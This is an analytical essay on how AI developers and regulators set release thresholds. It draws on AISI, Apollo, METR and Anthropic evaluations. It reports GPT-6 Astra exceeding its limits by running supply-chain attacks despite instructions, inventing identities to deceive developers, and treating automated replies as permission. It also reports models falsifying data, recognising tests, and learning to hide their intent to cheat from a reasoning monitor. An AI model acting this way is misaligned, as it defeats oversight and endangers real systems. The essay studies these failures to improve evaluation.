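thezvi, who writes a newsletter about AI, goes further and argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading and the challenge grows as models improve. This is a reasonable worry about GPT-6.2 Astra in particular. It showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, so the same score is weaker evidence of the same behaviour in use.

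### The AISI test of GPT-6 Astra

On the day OpenAI's decision became public, AISI published a finding about a different model, and some press reports confused the two. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* described the model AISI tested as "the underlying model" in a story about GPT-6.1. AISI's title names GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September with its cyber abilities restricted. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* distinguishes the two models and adds that GPT-6.1 Astra was also not the agent that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September.

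Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI gave it difficult cybersecurity challenges inside a simulation, with its cyber classifiers switched off. In the simulation, earlier attempts at the challenge have failed, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Other language models generate the response to every command, so nothing Astra does can reach a real system. OpenAI describes the set-up in the model's system card.

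One way to cheat is a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others will install. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never completed one, though AISI gave it a smaller set of tests. GPT-6 Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

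The 29.2% rate applies to this situation, which AISI modelled on real incidents to see whether the failure would recur. Ordinary users rarely create anything like it. If it arose in one session in 100,000, a service with 20 million sessions a month would have 200 such sessions, and at AISI's rate about 58 would end in an attack. If the classifiers stopped 90% of those attacks, about six would get through. The one in 100,000 and the 90% are guesses, and a reviewer would need real values for both before comparing AISI's result with a limit on harm.

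The instructions also strongly affect how often a model misbehaves. OpenAI reports a separate AISI run in which GPT-6 Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Anyone setting a threshold has to specify which instructions the testers will use.

Graders also need a rule for what counts as permission. GPT-6 Astra often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. AISI regarded the attacks as failures to follow instructions, which seems right, since nobody with authority had agreed to them. But a test that counted any reply as consent would have produced a much lower failure rate.

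AISI's main reservation is that GPT-6 Astra may have recognised that the test was a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly judges that its targets are fake, the real danger is smaller than the test suggests. But models from other companies have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model's belief that its targets are fake offers limited protection to real systems.

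### When tests disagree about which version is worse

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra mostly gave the opposite result to AISI's. The table compares the two models on several kinds of unwanted behaviour.

| What testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for a way round an access warning | 64% | 19% |
| Retrying or bypassing after an automated reviewer refused an action | 5% | 0% |
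| Attacking a planted target outside a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Unintended outcomes in office software, such as unauthorised purchases | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding work from inside OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completing a supply-chain attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Under a rule that each version must be no worse than the last, GPT-6 Astra would pass the first five tests and fail the sixth. Part of the AISI gap may reflect skill, because AISI counts completed attacks and GPT-6 Astra is better at hacking. It would complete more attacks than a less skilled model that tried equally often. Skill can't explain the whole gap if AISI is right that GPT-6 Astra also engaged in more unsanctioned activity generally. Counting attempts and completed attacks separately would help reviewers distinguish a model's inclination to attack from its ability.

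Absolute rates of unwanted behaviour depend on the test, as catch rates do. In the table, GPT-6 Astra's highest rate is more than 400 times its lowest nonzero rate.

The replayed coding work most closely resembles ordinary use, at least by OpenAI's employees. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 real tasks and used an automated monitor to flag behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. The monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. However, GPT-6 Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

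Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of unwanted behaviour in GPT-6 Astra but concluded that they were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. In one simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo also had only three days for testing.

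### How relative thresholds drift

A relative threshold is attractive because nobody has to decide how much misbehaviour is acceptable, but the small increases it allows can add up over successive releases. Suppose the coding agent starts with a failure rate of 0.5%, half its limit, and each new version may be up to 10% worse than the one before. The eighth new version could then exceed the limit even though every version met the relative threshold.

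| Updates since the start | Highest rate the rule allows | Multiple of the starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.55% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.73% | 1.5 |
| 7 | 0.97% | 1.9 |
| 8 | 1.07% | 2.1 |

Every version passes, yet the eighth update exceeds the 1% limit that the developer worked out from its risk tolerance, because eight increases of 10% multiply the rate by 1.1⁸, or about 2.14. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in just under a year. At that pace, the eighth would arrive after about 19 months.

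Measurement error makes the drift worse. Testers would need about 260,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.55%. With 3,000 runs of each, they would have the same chance only if the rate roughly doubled. A developer that holds back a model only when tests show a statistically significant rise could let the rate double in a single update.

The remedy is for the developer to compare every new version with a fixed reference version whose behaviour it has judged acceptable, or to set an absolute limit, as in the coding agent's trace record. With a fixed reference and a 10% allowance, no version may exceed 0.55%, however many updates came before it.

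The developer has to keep the reference model in working order and rerun it on each new version of the test, rather than rely on its old scores. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and test sets change. The reference should also be a model the developer has released. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with the shelved GPT-6.1, for instance, would have let OpenAI count a partial recovery as an improvement. In the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra.

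Comparing the model with its previous version is still useful. It can reveal a sudden change while the model is within its absolute limit, and engineers can look for the cause while they still remember what they altered.

### Vetoes and numerical gates

A veto can stop a failure that nobody has thought to measure. The expert testers in the GPT-4o case had no sycophancy score, but they noticed something that the automated tests had missed. People are much worse at noticing rare failures. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of serious misbehaviour in the replayed coding work, a reviewer who read 500 sessions would have only about a one-in-four chance of seeing even one case, and could not tell whether the rate had doubled since the last version.

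Numerical gates and reviewers' vetoes can both fail because the company wants to release. Managers can get round a numerical gate without changing the number, by replacing the test, scoring it more leniently or deciding that the failures were unrepresentative. They can get round a veto by treating it as advice, which is roughly what OpenAI did with its testers' doubts in 2025. They can also choose reviewers who seldom object, or give them the model the day before launch. Overriding a numerical gate leaves a record if the developer wrote down the test and scoring rule in advance, but ignoring a reviewer's unease may leave none.

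Vetoes also produce false no-gos, since a reviewer may simply dislike a model's new tone. Making the objection a temporary hold can limit this. The reviewer describes what seems wrong, and a team has a fixed time, perhaps a week, to build a test for it. A named person then decides whether to release the model and gives written reasons. If the problem proves real, the description becomes a new trace record, and later versions must also meet a numerical threshold.

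A veto's value depends on who can overrule it. After GPT-4o, OpenAI promised that qualitative concerns could block a launch, but it didn't give any particular tester the power to block one. Its training guidelines would give senior managers a firmer veto, but over training runs, not releases.

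## Thresholds chosen because they are easy to measure

A numerical threshold can be weak even before any manager tries to get around it, if whoever set it chose a quantity that was easy to measure but only loosely connected to the harm. There is usually a good reason for the choice. The number may take little effort to obtain, be available early or be hard to dispute. Such a number can still be useful if reviewers remember how loose the connection is.

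### Training compute

The EU and California both use training compute to decide which models their rules cover. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶.

A developer can calculate training compute from the number of chips and the length of the training run before the run begins, so regulators can know which models to expect. Two people with the same records will get nearly the same answer, and a model can't lower the figure by behaving well in a test. Both laws use compute to decide when a developer must assess and manage risk, not whether a model may be released. In the EU, a developer can argue that these duties shouldn't apply to its model even though it is above the threshold, and the Commission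 can apply them to a model below it.

The Frontier Model Forum points out that the filter can miss a small model with harmful abilities and can overwhelm evaluators with large models that have only harmless abilities.

The first error grows as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would drop below the EU's threshold in just over two years. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold to follow the ability, but it would then cover more and more models that lack it.

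Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model it had released earlier that year. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI getting more out of the later phases of training, when a model learns to reason through problems. A compute threshold set between the two would have applied to the weaker model but not the stronger one.

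Models that reason at length create another gap. They do better on hard problems when they write out more steps before answering, but that computation happens after training, so it doesn't count towards either legal threshold.

### Multiplied scores

The risk priority number from failure mode and effects analysis is the product of three scores from 1 to 10, for how severe a failure is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Many engineers act on any failure that scores above a cutoff, often 100. The table applies this to two invented failures of an AI model.

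| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps someone make a deadly weapon | 10 | 3 | 3 | 90 | Passes |
| The agent saves files in the wrong format | 3 | 6 | 6 | 108 | Fails |

The team would have to fix the file formats and could leave the weapon alone. The arithmetic goes wrong because the scores are ranks. A severity of 10 might stand for thousands of deaths and a severity of 3 for a wasted afternoon, yet in the product the first counts for only a little over three times the second. (The calculation of the coding agent's limit also multiplied its steps together, but those were counts and probabilities, which people can meaningfully multiply.)

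People may also be tempted to adjust the scores to meet a cutoff. If someone on the team persuades the others to lower the agent's detection score from 6 to 5, the product falls to 90 and the failure passes. The American car industry's manual advised against cutoffs in 2008, partly because teams spent their time justifying lower scores.

In 2019 the American and German industry associations published a joint handbook that dropped the product of the three scores. They objected that it weighted the scores equally and so produced similar numbers for very different risks. Engineers now look up each combination of scores in a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority, with most weight on severity.

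Multiplied scores can still help a team with several hundred failure modes decide which to discuss first. For a release decision, the team needs at least one rule that applies regardless of the multiplied score, such as a separate review of every failure with a severity of 9 or 10.

### Averages

Suppose a developer tests whether its model refuses ten categories of dangerous request. The model refuses 99.9% of requests in nine categories and 90% in the tenth. Its average is 98.9%, so it passes a threshold of 98%, although it fails a hundred times as often in the tenth category as in the others. If the developer raised the other nine to 100%, the average would rise to 99% without any improvement in the tenth.

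An attacker who wants what the tenth category covers will face only that category's 90%. For harm that adds up over ordinary use, the average would be fair if the developer weighted each category by its share of real requests.

Developers have a statistical reason to prefer the average, since it uses every request in the test. With 100 requests in each of ten categories, finding no failures across all 1,000 rules out a failure rate above about 0.3%, whereas finding none in a single category rules out only a rate above about 3%. To show that every category is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 requests in each with no failures, or 3,000 in all. The smaller test can't show that the tenth category is below 1%, even if it finds no failures there.

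### Predictive loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* to propose limits on AI development based partly on a number his researchers have tracked for years.

During pretraining, the first main phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it didn't see in training. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

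OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code. The table's middle column converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model assigned to the correct token. This assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, capable of fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, able to make good use of written reasoning |
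| 0.76 | 47% | A model that produced groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, which nobody can yet name |

Pachocki's main reason for watching loss is that new abilities come chiefly from better pretraining, often before anyone has thought to test for them. Loss has also continued to register progress, while the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4. And loss works as a measure regardless of how much of the research AI does. Pachocki thinks that AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring probably won't keep up.

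He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the present method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he set neither a first limit nor a date. OpenAI's chief executive and president backed the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ", but they gave no number either.

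Of the four difficulties Pachocki himself lists, the most damaging is that loss doesn't reflect advances made after pretraining, such as the step-by-step reasoning that greatly increased what models can do. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss on OpenAI's own graph, although they are almost three years apart. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss might not have restricted the development of reasoning models at all. It would also give a developer close to the limit a reason to put its effort into later phases of training, where progress doesn't count toward the limit.

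Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 800, but one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800 longer ones, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, and the second looks much weaker. Microsoft could report a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. In remarks quoted by thezvi, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies may have to measure loss per byte of text instead. That would solve the problem with tokens, but companies would still need to agree on which text to use.

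The other two difficulties are in interpreting a particular loss value. Loss doesn't correspond directly to a task that anyone cares about, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. No model could predict text perfectly, so loss also has a floor above zero, and he doesn't know where it is. If the floor is 0.6, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the loss above the floor. If it is 0.3, the same fall removes 13%. Evenly spaced limits on loss could therefore allow very uneven increases in ability.

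A limit would also need to leave time to act. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent pace, compared with 2.7 years at the earlier one. Some of the acceleration may not be real, since thezvi reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits its set of test text is small, though thezvi doubts that explanation.

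OpenAI wants limits on how intelligent AI becomes "relative to people", and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, is a strange choice for that. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were worse at this task than even fairly small models of the time. No perplexity value marks the point at which a model matches a person in intelligence, so finding that point would take other tests.

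Enforcement would also be difficult. Infocom, a Greek technology site, relayed TechCrunch's observation that outsiders can't verify figures based on OpenAI's private code, and noted that OpenAI had not said how anyone would enforce the limits. Because a higher loss looks safer, a company could stay within the limits by testing its model on a kind of text it had rarely seen in training. Pachocki describes a similar effect, though not a deliberate one, in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predicted code poorly because of their training data, so their loss on code understates their general ability.

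Anthropic answered on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, judges such a limit by whether it would help prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, which is at least a specific failure that the limit could be traced to.

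Loss would work better as a warning than as a test for release. Developers can measure it before later training turns a model into a capable agent, and an unexpected fall could prompt them to look for abilities nobody has listed. A high loss shouldn't clear a model for release, because the model gains much of its ability in later training.

### Tests that become training targets

Even a measurement that closely tracks the harm can stop doing so once developers train against it. Suppose the coding agent reaches outside its folder in 15 of 300 test scenarios, a rate of 5%. Engineers train it on those 15 until it handles them all correctly, then rerun the same 300 and find no failures. That result would normally rule out a rate above 1%. But if the agent has mostly learned to recognise those 15 situations, its rate in new ones might have fallen only to 4%. The 1% limit is valid only if the scenarios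 are a fresh sample of the agent's work, and after the training they no longer are.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat while training on coding tasks, for example by making the tests of its code end early. A second model that read its written reasoning caught about 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. The researchers then trained the model with a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model stopped writing down its intentions but still cheated at a significant rate. A reviewer with a threshold for detected cheating would have seen the score improve and passed the model.

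Developers have to train on the failures they find in order to fix them. But if they base the release decision on hidden scenarios, comparing the scores on the training scenarios with those on the hidden ones (0% and 4% in the example) shows how much of the improvement carries over to new situations. The hidden set needs replacing from time to time, because engineers who see its results after every change will gradually tune the agent to it, even if they never see the scenarios.

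Likewise, a developer that trains a model against one monitor needs a second monitor, not used in training, to check whether the behaviour has stopped.

### An audit of existing thresholds

A reviewer can look for all of these weaknesses by comparing a company's thresholds with its list of failure modes, ideally using trace records:

- Thresholds with no failure mode: for each number, ask what would go wrong, and for whom, if a model exceeded it. Sometimes the only answer will be that the company already ran the test.
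- Failure modes with no threshold: for each harm on the list, ask which result would stop a release. If there is none, the company should say what protects people instead.
- Models that could pass and still do harm: try to describe one in detail. If that takes five minutes, an attacker or an unlucky training run could probably produce one.
- Models that would fail harmlessly: describe one of these too. If they are common, managers will get used to overriding the threshold.

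The table applies the audit to four published thresholds. Two come from the Future of Life Institute's summary of xAI's August 2025 framework. One of these uses MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt pressures it to lie.

| Threshold | Failure mode behind it | A harmful model that passes | A harmless model that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: 10²⁵ training operations | None in particular | A small, efficient model that reasons at length | A large model with no dangerous ability |
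| xAI: answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | Misuse, with no specific scenario | One that refuses nearly everything but answers fully on one dangerous topic | One that often answers, but wrongly |
| xAI: dishonest in fewer than half of cases on MASK | Loss of control, with no specific scenario | One that is honest in the test and conceals sabotage at work | A weak chatbot that plays along when told to fib |
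| OpenAI "High": meaningful help to novices with known biological or chemical threats | Terrorism by people who now lack the skill | One whose help lies in laboratory problems that the testers left out | One that scores well on written questions but is little use at the bench |

The EU's threshold is the least closely tied to harm, but errors in it have the mildest consequences, because exceeding it triggers an assessment rather than a ban. xAI's two thresholds matter more. A model that answers 4% of restricted questions meets the first, yet if each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, a user who asks 20 times has a 56% chance of getting an answer. The second, a limit on dishonesty, is hard to derive from any risk tolerance, since a model that lies in 49% of cases would meet it.

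xAI's numbers do have one advantage over OpenAI's wording. Anyone who runs the tests can see whether a model is within the limits, and can tell if the company later changes them. "Meaningful help" has a much clearer failure mode behind it but leaves the number to whoever designs the test. The institute found that xAI's limits were not tied to any specific threat scenario or safeguard, and that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds.

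The institute's comparison also shows that some failure modes have no threshold. It lists no numerical limit from xAI for cyberattacks, although the company planned to add more benchmarks. The institute found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

### Grading the frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, carried out a much larger audit in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

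All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. For example, SaferAI found that OpenAI did not explicitly link its capability thresholds to a risk tolerance. Outsiders can't easily examine a tolerance that a company only implies through its choice of safeguards. Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified, so their thresholds can cover only harms they have already listed.

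Much of what these scores measure is already achievable, even in a young industry. SaferAI took the highest score any company had achieved on each criterion and calculated that a company matching them all would get 54%, three times the median. On analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds, this composite company would score only 39%. Companies can improve their governance mostly by copying what others already do, but none has yet shown how to connect thresholds to risk well.

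The grades have some of the weaknesses of the thresholds they assess. Each overall score is an average, so a company could raise its score by documenting its committees more fully without making its tolerance any less vague. SaferAI graded whether a commitment was present in the document, and acknowledges that this doesn't measure the commitment's quality or what the company does in practice. Companies could also raise their scores by writing their frameworks to suit the criteria, without changing how they decide to release a model.

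Since the December 2025 scores, Anthropic has rewritten its policy around risk reports, Google DeepMind published a new version of its framework in April 2026, and OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework in May. The scores are therefore a baseline for those companies, not an assessment of their current rules.

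## When thresholds are rewritten as models approach them

A company may reword a threshold because it has learned more about the failure, or because a model is about to cross it. Outsiders often can't tell which, since a threshold's flaws are also most likely to become apparent when a model is close to it. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a good case study because Anthropic has reworded it several times and METR has twice reviewed how the company assessed the risk.

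The feared failure is that models improve faster than people can check and protect them. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) describes how this could happen. A company hands much of its coding and experimenting to its best model, so the next model arrives sooner and does even more of the work. Each round leaves less time to find out whether a model is safe before it helps build its successor. Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in October 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic also described how very fast research under human control could upset the balance of power within and between countries, even if no model misbehaved.

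All of this would happen inside the company, so a threshold that applied only at public release would come too late.

### How the wording changed

The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, gave two ways for a model to reach the AI research threshold. The model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress in one, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. It estimated that pace at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35², or a little over 1,000-fold in a year.

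| Date | What the threshold or assessment concerned | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Automating an entry-level researcher's work, or two years of progress in one | Task tests; growth in effective compute |
| March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate thresholds | The same |
| February 2026 | Automating research in key fields, including AI | Task tests; a survey of staff |
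| August 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | The trend in benchmark scores |

### A staff survey in place of saturated tests

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was close to saturating all of the company's tests of AI research skill. Among the staff who used the model most, the median estimate was that it doubled their productivity. *wunan's Shortform* quotes the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected that these estimates were inflated but thought Anthropic had offered very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration.

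By February, saturated tests could provide little more information about Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic also relied on a survey of staff who used it. The company judged that the model was far from being able to fully automate research in key fields and rated the risk "very low".

METR agreed with the rating in May but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report didn't establish it. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

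METR accepted the rating because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. That evidence arrived after the model's release, so a reviewer deciding in February wouldn't have had it. METR could also draw on non-public material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions five redacted passages from an earlier review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

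### Measuring the pace of progress

The Anthropic Risk Report of August 2026 lists an updated AI research threshold among the changes since February. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the new wording. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, subject to these conditions:

- The comparison covers both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
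- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continued, it would probably produce even greater acceleration.

The last two conditions connect the threshold to the feared failure, because an acceleration that came only from hiring wouldn't be self-reinforcing. They also give a company more ways to argue that it hasn't reached the threshold.

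The choice of baseline can decide whether a threshold is met. Suppose, using invented figures, that an index of model ability is rising by 30 points a year, that Anthropic would have expected 15 without AI, and that the fastest sustained rise it has seen without AI was 18. The current pace is 2 times the first baseline and 1.67 times the second, so a threshold of twice the baseline would be met only if the first were used.

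Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Analysts estimate acceleration by choosing a date and dividing the score's yearly growth after it by the yearly growth before it. *Over eight months of progress in two* cites two such estimates that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April.

| Where the trend changes | Growth before, points a year | Growth after, points a year | Ratio |
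|---|---|---|---|
| At Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| At Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The first ratio falls short of a doubling, and the second far exceeds it. The second depends on very little data after the change, so it may reflect a single jump rather than a new trend. A company therefore has to set the date and the minimum number of later models before it sees the scores.

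In August, Anthropic concluded that its leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that progress had sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI, but thought its models had been key to sustaining the faster trend. The Next Web noted that Claude was by then writing most of the code added to the company's products. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic also had an internal model that seemed more powerful than its best public one. Research with that model could therefore speed up without a new release.

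The evidence from September was similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the model's effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the acceleration estimate in that card was at least 1.5 times.

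Between those two cards, Anthropic published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "led". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work that Claude leads can't be compared directly with a limit on the pace of progress.

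### METR's November study

METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate, which allows for more kinds of uncertainty, was about two times (range 1.3 to 3).

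METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Rodriguez reports that METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. METR also cautioned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than open-ended research.

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR had criticised self-reported figures of this kind in May. A 12-fold gain in productivity is compatible with a doubling of progress. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, perhaps because staff had to wait for experiments to finish, the whole would take about half as long. This is one reason to keep productivity and progress separate, as Anthropic's policy does.

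On the same day, METR published its assessment of the August conclusion, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold. It calculated that figures in the private version of the August report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. The phrase "less than a factor of 2" was literally true, but few readers of the public version would have guessed how close the number was to 2.

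Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed by July. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, concluded from her colleagues' wider study that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

Outsiders can't check much of this. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions by saying that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason follows from the threat model, since a faster rival would make the feared failure more likely, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's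 judgement.

### How Anthropic met a threshold that its newest model had not

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn and had to describe its main risks in a prospectus. Zinner compared three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, and removed a sentence saying it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

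A day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2. It wrote in the system card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

Both statements can be true because the threshold covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes. In the card, Anthropic judged one model by the evidence so far, while in the prospectus it based its determination on future models and its overall rate of progress. A developer whose pace is now 1.9 times the old one, and rising, can reasonably conclude that its pace will soon reach twice the old one.

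Using expectations makes sense for this failure because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produced them. If a company waited until the scores showed a clear doubling, it would be responding to work it had already done. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say in the prospectus which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Zinner also found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

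thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that Mythos 5.2 had itself met the threshold. Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were two or more. Anthropic also wrote that a lasting change of slope now fitted the scores better than the one-time jump it had reported earlier.

The numbers neither establish nor rule out a doubling. Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as having met the threshold too, by the standard it applied to Claude Opus 4. The difference matters little in practice while Anthropic accepts that the company as a whole has met the threshold. It would matter more if Anthropic later revised its forecast and cited the card as evidence that no model had ever met it.

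The share sale, which Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) valued at up to $64.4 billion, gave Anthropic a reason to present its risks as manageable. But investors can sue a company for omitting an important known risk from its prospectus, which may be why the determination appeared there first.

### What Anthropic did next

The threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The company said it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. Its policy sets out plans for this stage. In a state the policy calls "eyes on everything", Anthropic would record all critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. The plans also include ambitious security research and systematic alignment tests.

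Some of this was already under way. Mint reported that in August roughly 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time, and an automated monitor checked every action they took. That covers one platform well, but the plan is to cover all critical work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October, almost three months ahead of the target date, the company met its goal of building an automated search for jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of its bug-bounty participants.

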